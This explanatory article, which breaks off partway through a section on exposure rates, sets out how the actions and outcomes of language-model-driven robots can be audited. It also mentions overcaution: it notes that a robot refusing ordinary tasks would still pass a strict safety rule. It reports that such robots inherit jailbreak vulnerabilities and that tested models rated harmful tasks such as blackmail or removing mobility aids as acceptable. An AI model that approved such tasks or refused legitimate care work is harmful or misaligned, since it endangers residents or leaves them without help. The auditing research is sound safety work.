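# Formal audits of what robots do: actions, outcomes, trust and accountability in robots run by language models

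## Robots run by language models, and what an audit is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can answer questions, follow instructions and draw up plans in ordinary words. An LLM-driven robot uses an LLM, or a model built on one, to interpret instructions, plan the work or issue the commands that move the motors. These robots are a form of embodied AI, which covers all AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world through a machine body. A formal audit of such a robot is a documented examination of its actions and their outcomes. An identified auditor compares the evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and writes a finding that someone must respond to.

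### From an instruction to a movement

In many humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human shape), one model draws up a plan and another turns it into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, has this design. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one of Google DeepMind's own demonstrations, in which someone asks Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the green bin.

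The request and images from the robot's cameras go first to the planning model, which has to find the can and the bin in the images and break the request into steps. According to its model card (a fact sheet from the maker), Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner takes in text, images, video and audio and outputs only text. Text can't move the robot by itself, so the planner calls tools, which are pieces of software that a developer has declared to the model and that run when the model writes out their name and settings. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, name action models, navigation software and web search as examples.

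The tool that produces movement may be a skill, which is a routine that engineers wrote or trained for one job, such as opening a gripper. It may instead be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), one such model takes in text, images, and numbers from the robot's sensing of its own body, and outputs actions as numbers.

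*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the different ways VLAs produce those numbers. Some divide the range of possible movement into a fixed set of tokens, the units that language models output, and generate a movement much as they would a sentence. Others generate continuous motion by diffusion or flow matching, which start with random numbers and refine them step by step into a usable path. Some models also predict several future actions in one pass, which is faster, but the robot then briefly acts on an image that is already out of date.

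The low-level controller is software below the VLA that turns a requested movement into forces at the joints. Google DeepMind recommends that builders leave balance, force control and collision avoidance to such controllers and add hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

One such mechanism is an independent safety stop, which has its own sensors or switch and cuts or limits movement regardless of the models' output. It is easy to confuse with a stop ordered by the planner, which depends on the same model that may have misjudged the scene. Hansen and Xu report a stop of this second kind, in which their model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind writes that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

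All this runs in a loop, because the planner also uses video of the work to check whether a step is complete. Hansen and Xu report that in the maker's tests, the planner sorted video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A planner that misjudges progress may start the next step before the current one is finished.

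Some robots lack one or more of these parts. Qin and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, issued commands for the robot's hand directly from images, with no training for the task. Its average success rate over 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark was low, at 22.48%, but still higher than the 19.34% of the best specially trained robot model in the comparison. The planner can also pass its steps to a person who moves the robot's arm from a distance (teleoperation), and Hansen and Xu tested that arrangement as well.

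### Where these robots work

Sales statistics classify robots by job or shape, so they don't show how many are run by language models. The International Federation of Robotics gives the widest count in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, with almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for carrying goods, and hospitality and cleaning robots were the next largest groups. The federation collected these figures from 238 suppliers and did not extrapolate them to the whole industry. It reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) that year, and says that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a human teleoperator.

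Humanoid shipments have since grown quickly, though analysts disagree about the rate. A1.ro's *Roboții umanoizi se vând deja online*, a Romanian news report, gives three estimates for the first half of 2026: about 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, about 22,000 from Counterpoint and nearly 25,000 from IDC.

The disagreement over what the machines do is larger. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at over 60%. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, which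 also fits poorly with Smart Analytics Global's 50% figure for that year. The firms probably classify uses differently, since a robot hired to dance at a shop opening is both commercial and entertainment. Shipment totals are also a poor guide to how many humanoids do regular work around people who are not there to watch them.

Makers' own figures make the field sound more advanced, but nobody outside the companies appears to have checked them. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, says it had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* in Global Times. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from a company promoting its own certification scheme, repeats statements from other makers: Agility Robotics reports commercial use of its Digit robot in logistics sites, Diligent Robotics reports over 1.25 million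 autonomous hospital deliveries by its Moxi robot, and 1X Technologies is shipping NEO, a humanoid for the home. The delivery figure does not show how many deliveries a language model planned, or how many went to the wrong place. A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq in July 2026 says remote human operators supply 30 to 40% of NEO's operation, but gives no source.

At least one of the models described above is awkward to use in hospitals and care homes, because Google DeepMind forbids using its planner for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example.

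### The five parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation that is based on evidence and typically tests whether something complies with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. An audit of a robot has five parts. Suppose a hospital requires its delivery robot to get a staff member's approval before entering a patient's room.

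The *auditor* is the named person or body that examines the matter and signs the result. The *audited party* is whoever must answer for the findings: the robot's maker, the supplier of its software, or the deployer, which is the organisation or person that puts the robot to use (here the hospital). The robot cannot be the audited party because it cannot contest a finding or pay for a repair.

The *criteria* are the requirements the auditor judges against, in this case the rule about rooms. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that auditing requires criteria set in advance, and that these can be technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. The order matters because someone who writes the criteria after reading the logs can pass or fail any robot at will.

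*Evidence* is anything that bears on the criteria, such as the robot's position log, video from the corridor, the record of approvals and the ward staff's recollections. The *finding* is a written judgment of whether the evidence meets each criterion. It comes with a follow-up, which distinguishes an audit from a report by requiring the audited party to correct, explain or dispute any fault by a set date.

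An audit doesn't require anyone to understand how the language model works internally. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability, the capacity of a system and its surrounding processes to undergo such an evaluation, from explainability, which concerns making a system's decisions understandable to people. If the position log and the approvals are sound, an auditor can establish that the robot entered a room without permission, even if the auditor doesn't know why it did.

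Several other activities resemble audits and often supply material for them. One is the benchmark, which runs a model through a fixed set of test cases and produces a score. According to Parada, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, measures, among other things, whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain. A benchmark score is evidence about the model under test conditions. It does not show what a particular robot did on a particular hospital ward on a given day, and a bad score does not oblige anyone to act.

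Certification is a decision, usually made before sale or use, that a product meets stated requirements. An audit may be one step towards it. Certifying robots of this kind is difficult because they change. Eide and Holt point out that a robot that keeps learning on site may be substantially different ninety days after its assessment. An audit can examine the version that was running.

Live monitoring is worth having simply because it can slow or stop a robot as it works. It also leaves records, but it doesn't produce a finding. An accident investigation produces a finding about a single event, and it looks for all the causes, including those that involved no broken rule. An auditor can review a month without accidents and still find that the robot entered eleven rooms without approval.

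Audits also differ by who conducts them. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine its work. They have the easiest access to code and data, and they can get a fault repaired before release. But Verma and colleagues write that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent, partly because firms rarely share the results. In a customer audit, the buyer examines the supplier or pays someone else to do it. For example, a chain of care homes might check how a robot maker tests its software updates. The contract determines what the buyer may see. A third-party audit comes from a body with no stake in the robot or the sale, such as a regulator, an accredited firm or a university group. Verma and colleagues consider external audits more objective, but they caution that if these audits take place only after deployment, repairs come late and harmful effects may spread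 in the meantime.

Their definition requires an audit to be independent, so strictly read it would exclude internal audits. In practice people use the word more loosely, and Verma and colleagues themselves use it for both internal and external audits. At a minimum, auditors should not examine their own work.

### Why audit robots at all

The most obvious reason is that a robot's errors are physical. An opinion article in Fair Observer notes that a machine can strike someone if it misreads their movement, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question can mislead them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) separates deliberate from accidental physical harm. For deliberate harm, it cites research showing that robots inherit their language models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Accidental harm can occur without malice, even when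 no part is broken and every joint moves as the controller commanded. The paper's example is a humanoid that fails to work out that a full glass of milk will not stay on a tilted table.

Engineers have worked on robot safety for decades, as Perlo and colleagues acknowledge, and international standards already cover collision forces and emergency stops. But those standards concern what the robot does physically. Eide and Holt argue that they do not address whether it can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline to act. A safety stop that measures distance, for example, cannot detect that the robot has picked up the wrong parcel.

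Perlo and colleagues find existing policy underdeveloped in three areas: certification, evaluation and monitoring after deployment. Certification works tolerably for self-driving cars, which mostly stay on roads, but no process exists for certifying robots that may enter homes, shops and schools. The laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms cannot realistically certify these robots, and it is unclear which regulator would be responsible. Embodied systems have few reliable benchmarks for evaluation, and no law enforces them across the main kinds of risk. Policy is vaguest on monitoring after deployment, including the rules on "black boxes" that preserve data about accidents. Perlo and colleagues ask whether users, the government or a private body should do the monitoring. They propose mandatory certification before deployment.

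This diagnosis comes from reading policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, not from a count of accidents, so it shows where oversight is missing but not how much harm results. Part of it is also out of date, because new benchmarks such as ASIMOV-Agentic have appeared. However, Eide and Holt, who are promoting their own scheme, note that academic benchmarks don't produce a certificate that a hospital's buyers could rely on. Audits are most relevant to the monitoring gap, because an auditor needs records of what the robot did once it was in use.

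### The wrong cup

The following case is invented. A care home uses an LLM-driven robot to fetch things for its residents. A care worker tells the robot to bring a resident her drink. The resident has a swallowing disorder, and an ordinary drink could make her choke. The robot picks up another resident's cup, which contains an ordinary drink, carries it to her and puts it within her reach. She takes hold of the cup, but a nurse sees this and stops her before she drinks, so nobody is hurt.

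## What counts as a robot's action, and how actions are judged

An auditor of the wrong-cup case must first write down what the robot did, and several descriptions are true. The robot obeyed a care worker's order. It picked up a cup, moved its arm along a certain path and put the cup down within a resident's reach. It also served a resident somebody else's drink. These all describe the same few minutes, but the robot would pass an audit under some descriptions and fail under others.

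In an audit, an action is something the robot does or deliberately doesn't do, described at a stated level. Most actions can be described at four levels: plan, skill, movement and contact. The plan is the goal the robot pursued and the steps it chose. A skill is a single routine, such as picking up or putting down an object. Movement is the path, speed and force of the robot's parts, and contact is what the robot touched and how hard. An outcome is a change in people, property or surroundings that follows the action, such as a resident taking hold of a cup.

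| Level | What the robot did | What the auditor checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chose a cup and took it to the resident | Whether the drink was hers | Fail |
| Skill | Picked up, carried and put down a cup | Whether it dropped or spilled anything | Pass |
| Movement | Moved its arm to the table | Whether speed and force stayed within limits | Pass |
| Contact | Touched the cup and the table | Whether it touched a person | Pass |

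People with a stake in the verdict will prefer different rows. It can be true both that the arm made a smooth delivery, as its manufacturer might report, and that the robot did what staff asked, as the care home might report.

The wording matters within a level too. "Fetched a drink for the resident" and "fetched another resident's drink" both describe the plan, but only the second mentions the fault. To avoid missing the fault, auditors can write the level and the relevant details into the criterion. The delivery passes if the criterion is that the robot completes fetch requests, but if the criterion is that the robot gives residents only drinks labelled with their own names, the auditor has to check the label on the cup.

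### Refusals, omissions, remote control and harmful orders

A refusal is an action even if the robot doesn't move. Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who says "Give me my insulin". The robot should recognise that giving medicine is outside its authority, decline without distressing the resident, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. An auditor can judge each of these steps separately, which matters because a robot that declines politely but tells nobody may leave a diabetic resident without insulin.

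Omissions are harder to assess. Suppose the robot never looked at the name on the cup. That counts as an action only if the robot deliberately refrained from checking, but the auditor can't be expected to find an intention inside the machine. A more usable test is whether the robot's records show that it considered checking and rejected it, for example because the planner wrote that it could read the label and then skipped the step. Without such a record, there is strictly no action to judge. The auditor can still find that the robot did not meet the criteria if they require a check of the name, and whoever built or configured the robot has to answer for that.

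It is also hard to say when an omission happened. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of whether AI models understand physical danger, offers one answer. Five people watched each of a set of short, computer-generated videos, some of which showed an accident developing, and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. A robot that has a duty to intervene and has done nothing by that moment has omitted to act. The researchers kept only videos on which the five people roughly agreed, with a standard deviation below one second. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average.

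When a person steers a robot from a distance, the robot carries out the operator's plan. But its gripper can slip, the video link can lag, and its balance software can alter what the operator asked for. Eide and Holt's claim that a fully teleoperated robot can cause harm only when its operator does is therefore too simple. The auditor needs to know who or what was in control during each part of a run. Suppose an operator steers 40 of 100 segments without a fault, and the model steers the other 60 with faults in six. Overall, 94% of the segments are acceptable, but only 90% of those the model steered are.

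A robot can also do harm by faithfully carrying out an order. Suppose a care worker tells it to take away a walking frame to keep the resident in her chair, and the robot obeys promptly, moves gently and makes no mistakes. The order may shift the blame to the care worker, but it doesn't change what the robot did to the resident. Whether the robot should have refused depends on the audit criteria, so they have to state which orders it must refuse.

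### What the auditor judges against

Physical limits are usually the easiest criteria to check because many of them are numbers. In one example from Jindal and colleagues, a robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. Their limits also cover gripper shape, the space the robot may move in, and temperature. They drew on industrial standards, including ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. Even a numerical limit can require interpretation. For example, a robot without a thermometer has to infer from steam or frost whether an object is too hot or too cold to touch.

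Task specifications state what counts as doing the job, such as bringing the right drink to the right resident without spilling it, but they are nearly always incomplete. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes a robot that learns to place a cup of water on a table. The robot is rewarded for getting the cup to the right place, with no penalty for spilling water on nearby electronics. A careful person would move the electronics first, but few people would think to include that step in the specification.

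Social and legal norms concern how the robot treats people, such as whether it discriminates, respects privacy, or stands too close. Laws are written down, but customs differ from place to place, and an auditor should learn them from local people rather than rely on the robot's language model. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites evidence that prompting a model in the local language does not necessarily overcome its cultural defaults.

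The last kind of criterion is what the robot is authorised to do. Eide and Holt distinguish capability, which belongs to the robot, from permission, which depends on where it works and whom it serves. A robot might fetch the right insulin, prepare the right dose and hand it over steadily, and still fail because nobody had authorised it to handle medicine.

These criteria can conflict. If a resident falls in a room that the robot may not enter without approval, the robot stays within its scope by waiting outside but may breach a duty to help. Someone has to decide beforehand which requirement takes priority.

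### Marking a run piece by piece

Bharadhwaj also proposed a way to apply criteria to a long stretch of behaviour. He wrote about robots that learn by trial and error or from demonstrations, but his method works just as well for LLM-driven robots because it depends only on what the robot does.

Human auditors give the robot a list of tasks. The robot attempts each one and stops when it determines that the task is complete. The auditors then divide its trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions over time, into segments. They mark a segment acceptable only if it is both safe and in line with what people want. The score for a task is the share of its segments marked acceptable. These scores go on a specification sheet that comes with the robot, so that users can see which tasks to give it and which to avoid. Bharadhwaj's sample sheet lists three tasks with hypothetical scores of 0.87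 ± 0.11, 0.52 ± 0.08 and 0.67 ± 0.12, where the figure after each ± is the standard deviation across auditors.

In the full proposal, auditors also intervene during training. When they reject a segment, they replace the robot's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour as it learns, with another from a prepared set. Bharadhwaj says this isn't practical yet. Nobody can supervise a robot for the hours or days that training takes, frequent changes of reward may disrupt the learning, and good replacement rewards are hard to write. Marking a finished robot avoids these problems, but has a different one.

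Suppose a robot takes 100 seconds to deliver the cup, and the auditors mark each second. For 99 seconds it travels to the table without fault. In the last second it puts an ordinary drink within reach of a woman who could choke on it. It scores 0.99. Another robot that brings the right drink but moves clumsily for ten of its 100 seconds scores 0.90.

The score also depends on how the auditors divide the run. The dangerous delivery scores 0.90 with ten-second segments and zero if the whole delivery is one segment. If the kitchen is twice as far away and the trip takes 200 seconds, the score rises to 0.995, although the robot is no safer.

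Severity weights reduce the problem by counting worse segments more heavily. The score can be the number of acceptable segments divided by that number plus the total weight of the unacceptable ones. If a clumsy segment has a weight of 1 and a dangerous one a weight of 50, the wrong-cup delivery, with 99 acceptable segments and one dangerous one, scores 99/(99 + 50), or 0.66. Under a stricter veto rule, a single dangerous segment fails the whole task.

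| Robot's record | Plain fraction | With weights | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dangerous segment in 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | Fail |
| 10 clumsy segments in 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No veto |
| 1 dangerous segment in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.95 | Fail |

Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can reverse the ranking. If a dangerous segment has a weight below 11, the robot that served the wrong drink still scores higher than the clumsy one. Long uneventful runs also still reduce the effect of dangerous segments on the score, as the last row of the table shows.

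A veto prevents the dilution, but it makes the result depend on how long the test is. If every segment carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous error, the robot has a 90% chance of getting through 100 segments without one, and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. A maker could improve its odds by testing less, so a veto rule also needs a minimum test length. Bharadhwaj's proposal has neither weights nor a veto. A sensible rule would probably apply a veto to a short, defined list of dangerous actions and a score to everything else.

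### When auditors disagree

Suppose five auditors watch the video of the delivery. Two have read the resident's care plan and reject the segment in which the robot puts down the cup. The other three see a cup placed neatly on a table and accept it. Under a majority vote the segment is accepted, and the delivery gets a perfect score of 1.00. Averaging the five auditors' scores gives 0.996 ± 0.005, which looks nearly unanimous even though they split three to two on the only segment that mattered. Three were judging a skill and two were judging a plan, so they weren't really disagreeing about safety. A criterion that stated which of these levels to judge would have resolved the split.

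The spread can even be zero when the auditors disagree about every fault. If two auditors each reject ten segments out of 100, with no overlap, both give a score of 0.90. To detect this, someone has to compare their marks segment by segment. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, accounts for chance by assigning 1 to perfect agreement and 0 to the agreement expected by chance. These two auditors agree on 80% of segments. Two people who each rejected a tenth of the segments at random would agree on 82% on average, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

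Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which their five raters had low consensus, and kept test images only if at least 80% of raters agreed that an object in the picture broke the robot's limits. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs correct answers, but it leaves only cases that people find fairly clear. An auditor can't discard part of a real delivery just because colleagues disagree about it. It is better to record the disagreement and the reasons for it, and have a named person decide.

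### Discrimination and harmful instructions

Some faults do not appear in any one segment. A robot might stand one metre from one visitor and two metres from the next, and both distances could be acceptable. If it regularly keeps further away from disabled visitors, that is discrimination, but an auditor can see it only by comparing many encounters.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with language models in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They wrote prompts in which a robot has to decide something about a person, and changed only the description of the person. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each of a fixed set of answers. The procedure follows SayCan, an established method that uses a language model to score each of the robot's available actions as a continuation of the text. SayCan also considers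 how likely the robot is to succeed at each action, but Azeem and colleagues assumed the robot could do all of them equally well.

The tests used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (November 2022 version) and Mistral 7B (September 2023). In one prompt, an office-cleaning robot had to predict whether a room was clean, acceptable or dirty. GPT-3.5 gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8 when the occupant was a child, a teenager, a "young" person, someone with ADHD or a "gypsy", but not when the occupant was "Romani", although both words refer to the same group. Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 0.7 that Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people were a high security risk.

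In another prompt, the robot had to choose which of two people would help carry a heavy box. The order of the names can affect a model's choice, so the researchers averaged over both orders. GPT-3.5 preferred the person without a disability by an average of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means complete preference, whether or not the disability would affect lifting. For cooking dinner, the gap was 0.67. Mistral 7B preferred the person with a disability in both tasks, by 0.33 for carrying the box and 0.35 for cooking. These results depend heavily on the model and even on word choice, so an auditor would have to test the exact model in the robot.

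Judgments of a robot's actions also depend on what counts as harm. Azeem and colleagues treated the most negative answer to each prompt as the harmful one, but acknowledged that harm depends on viewpoint and context. In their summary, a robot standing far away from someone is harmful, though a visitor who dislikes robots might prefer the distance.

For their safety test, the researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail, theft, sexual predation and taking away people's mobility aids. Models had to rate how feasible each task was and, in one version of the prompt, whether it was acceptable. Four of the tasks, such as sorting people by their current emotion, were also impossible to do correctly.

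The researchers used a veto rule, under which a model counted as unsafe if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or one impossible task as feasible. Every model they tested was unsafe by this rule. They compared the rule to how engineers treat an aircraft part that fails in its first few tests.

This rule is arguably too strict, because a model may correctly judge that a theft is feasible and still refuse to commit it. Approving the removal of someone's walking aid is a much clearer failure. The rule is also lenient, because wrongly refusing an ordinary task, such as making coffee, counts as safe. That makes sense for deciding whether a robot is too dangerous to switch on. But a robot that refused everything would pass, and in a care home, refusing someone a glass of water matters too. The auditor would need a separate score for legitimate requests that the robot carried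 out.

The paper appeared in June 2024, so all its models are at least two years old. Its figures can't replace a test of a robot that runs a 2026 model.

### Who gets help first, in four languages

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, examined a different kind of choice, in which a robot must decide which person or group to help first. They wrote nine scenarios in care, education and public services. In one, a robot can give dementia therapy either to three residents or to one. In others, it chooses between a child and a grandparent, or between a company's chief executive and a homeless patient. They ran each scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

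The four models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all date from 2024 or early 2025. Each answered every scenario 100 times in each language under four prompt styles, making 57,600 decisions in all.

For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey that collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Respondents in all four countries favoured the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from the weakest national preference to the strongest, the United States scored 0.68 for sparing more people and Japan scored 0.00. A model that follows this pattern should choose the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one.

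The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how often the models put pairs of countries in the right order. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and near 0 if right and wrong orders cancel out or most pairs are tied. The overall tau was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while the other models ranged from −0.051 to 0.069. About 31% of the English and Spanish results followed the survey's order and also leaned the same way as the population, compared with 18.8% for Chinese and 17.3% for Japanese.

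A low score is not necessarily a fault. In just over half of all the combinations tested, a model gave the same answer all 100 times, and models that do this in every country produce ties. In the hotel evacuation, where a robot can help either three wheelchair users or one, 69% of results showed no difference between countries. Many people would accept a robot rescuing the larger group wherever it is. Ng and Kasneci do not claim that robots should copy national averages, which may conflict with discrimination law. The averages are also not ideal for this purpose, because they come from 2016 and 2017 and concern fatal crashes.

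Another finding is more useful to an auditor because it doesn't depend on a national average. In the American scenarios that compared people of different status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in an average of 3% of runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 90%. GPT-4o often favoured the lower-status person in care and the higher-status person in services. An organisation that switched its robots from one model to another could reverse who gets help first without anyone deciding to.

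Better prompts helped only partly. Telling the model which country it was in made no overall difference, and also asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.319. The examples describe the pattern that the researchers then looked for, so this improvement might seem circular. The researchers reply that the models did not simply copy the examples, because in the scenarios about larger and smaller groups, the share of results that followed the survey fell from 46% to 25% with the examples.

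Another technical weakness of the scenarios is that the larger, younger or higher-status party was always option A, so a model's preference for the first answer could look like a moral preference. Ng and Kasneci found that subtracting a small uniform bias barely changed the results, but they left a full swap of the options to later work.

### Tests of physical common sense

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. The first version, which appeared in March 2025, measured how often a model's yes-or-no judgments of safety matched people's (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports a match rate of 83.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

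Jindal and colleagues introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. It has 319 written scenarios based on American hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 generated images paired with a limit on what the robot may do. The researchers tested the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and smaller ones.

The three leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the best models reached only 74% when judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower with video than with text, by 40 points for GPT-5, 27 for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

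In the image test, a model received a limit, such as a maximum weight, and had to point to objects that the robot could handle safely. A response counted as a violation if any of its points landed on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These figures do not measure how often a robot would break its limits at work, because the researchers designed every image to contain at least one forbidden object. Eide and Holt cite the figures as evidence that models fail in cases like the insulin request, but the test contained no such requests and did not measure how well a model refuses them.

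A model can commit a violation even when it recognizes the danger. In one example, a robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking, glowing climbing rope. The model had to point to the safe items. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the rope as dangerously hot, but it misread the question as a request to find the dangerous object and pointed to the rope. Whether the model missed the danger or misread the question matters for fixing the fault, but a robot that reached for that point would burn its gripper in either case.

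Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, whose reasoning listed every object and then checked each one against the limit. The model's violation rate fell to the lowest of all the models compared. But the training examples were made by the same method as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in real kitchens and corridors.

The successor, ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026), measures refusals, requests for human help, and whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible. This is closer to what a robot's planner does in practice. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following safety limits and on tests with people nearby, but this is the company's judgment of its own model, and her announcement gives no scores.

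### From a worded answer to a moving arm

The models tested by Azeem and colleagues, Ng and Kasneci, and Jindal and colleagues produced probabilities, choices between two options, or points on a picture, and no robot moved in any of the tests.

A bad answer in such a test is still a serious warning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety in layers, from reasoning about the situation down to collision avoidance, but collision avoidance can't detect that the walking frame in the gripper belongs to someone who needs it. If the robot runs the same model with the same instructions as in the test, and has no separate filter, it will probably carry out an order that the planner approves.

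The test may also present a choice that the real robot would never face. Azeem and colleagues put people's ethnicity, religion or disability into the prompt. Some robots would never receive that information, though Azeem and colleagues point out that it could enter by accident, through conversation or from software that classifies what the camera sees. Ng and Kasneci made their models pick one of two parties, but a robot in a care home could call a nurse.

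A good answer is weaker evidence of how a robot will act. Asked in writing, a current model would probably say that someone with a swallowing disorder should not have an ordinary drink, but that doesn't help if the robot can't tell whose cup it is holding. In their safety test, Azeem and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the scene descriptions would be accurate, whereas a working robot has to produce those descriptions from its own cameras. The drop from text to video in ASIMOV-2.0 suggests how much can go wrong at that stage. Even if the planner chooses the right cup, the gripper may close on the one next to it. To check for these errors, an auditor has to put two labelled cups in front of the robot, ask for one of them, and see which it brings.

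## How outcomes are measured

In the wrong-cup case, the robot made a dangerous mistake and nobody was hurt. Another robot may bring a resident the right drink and set it down gently, and she may still choke. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would pass the first robot and suspect the second.

Checking only actions also has a drawback, because the criteria cover only faults that somebody anticipated. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, a study of self-driving cars tested between September 2014 and March 2017, found that the most common collision was another vehicle rear-ending the self-driving car, which happened about twice as often as rear-end collisions between ordinary cars. The self-driving car may have braked lawfully every time, so a check of its actions might find nothing wrong. The frequency of these collisions suggests that something about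 its driving surprised the drivers behind it, or that companies reported small bumps more faithfully than other drivers do.

### Harm, near misses and interventions

Harm is an outcome that injures someone, damages property or leaves a person worse off. Auditors need a more exact definition to count harms and other bad outcomes. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for working out which machine or person caused an accident. It defines an adverse outcome as a declared condition on the recorded state of the world. The condition is either true or false at any moment, for example that a person is closer to the robot than the safety limit allows, or that a finished product fails its acceptance test. The same method therefore covers an injury, a near miss and a ruined batch.

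For the care home, the condition could be that a drink labelled for someone else is within a resident's reach. That became true when the robot let go of the cup, and it stays on the record even though the nurse stepped in. But if no camera or scanner read the label, nobody can check afterwards whether the condition was met.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or someone's intervention. An intervention occurs whenever a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot. The two overlap only partly. A worker who frees a robot stuck under a table has intervened, though nobody was in danger. The number of interventions also depends on who is watching, so a robot with an inattentive supervisor gets a better record. If the nurse had been looking elsewhere and the resident had drunk without choking, the log would show no intervention and probably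 no near miss.

Eide and Holt propose three severity classes for events. S1 is a departure from procedure without injury, S2 is a minor injury or a near miss, and S3 is an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person. The wrong cup is an S2. If the resident had taken a sip and hurt her throat coughing, it would have been an S3 even if the injury was slight, because she is a vulnerable person.

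The same label can mean different things in different schemes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by the robotaxi company Waymo, also uses the labels S1 to S3, plus a lower class, S0, but its S2 is one of the two most serious classes of collision. Merging the two sets of records by label would therefore group near misses with serious collisions.

Eide and Holt's scale also puts every near miss in the same class, whether the nurse prevented a stained tablecloth or a death. Two grades for each near miss would be better, one for what happened and one for the worst that could plausibly have followed. Waymo's paper similarly counts simulated collisions alongside real ones, so an event still counts if a test driver takes over in time.

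### Events divided by what?

A count of events means little until the auditor divides it by exposure, which is the hours, tasks or miles of operation. Suppose a care-home robot is switched on for 400 hours, spends 100 of them carrying things, makes 2,000 deliveries and needs one intervention, when it is about to drop a tray. That is 0.25 interventions per 100 hours switched on, 1 per 100 hours of carrying, or 0.5 per 1,000 deliveries. A maker would naturally quote the first rate. The second is more informative because it excludes time when the robot couldn't drop a tray, such as when it was charging.

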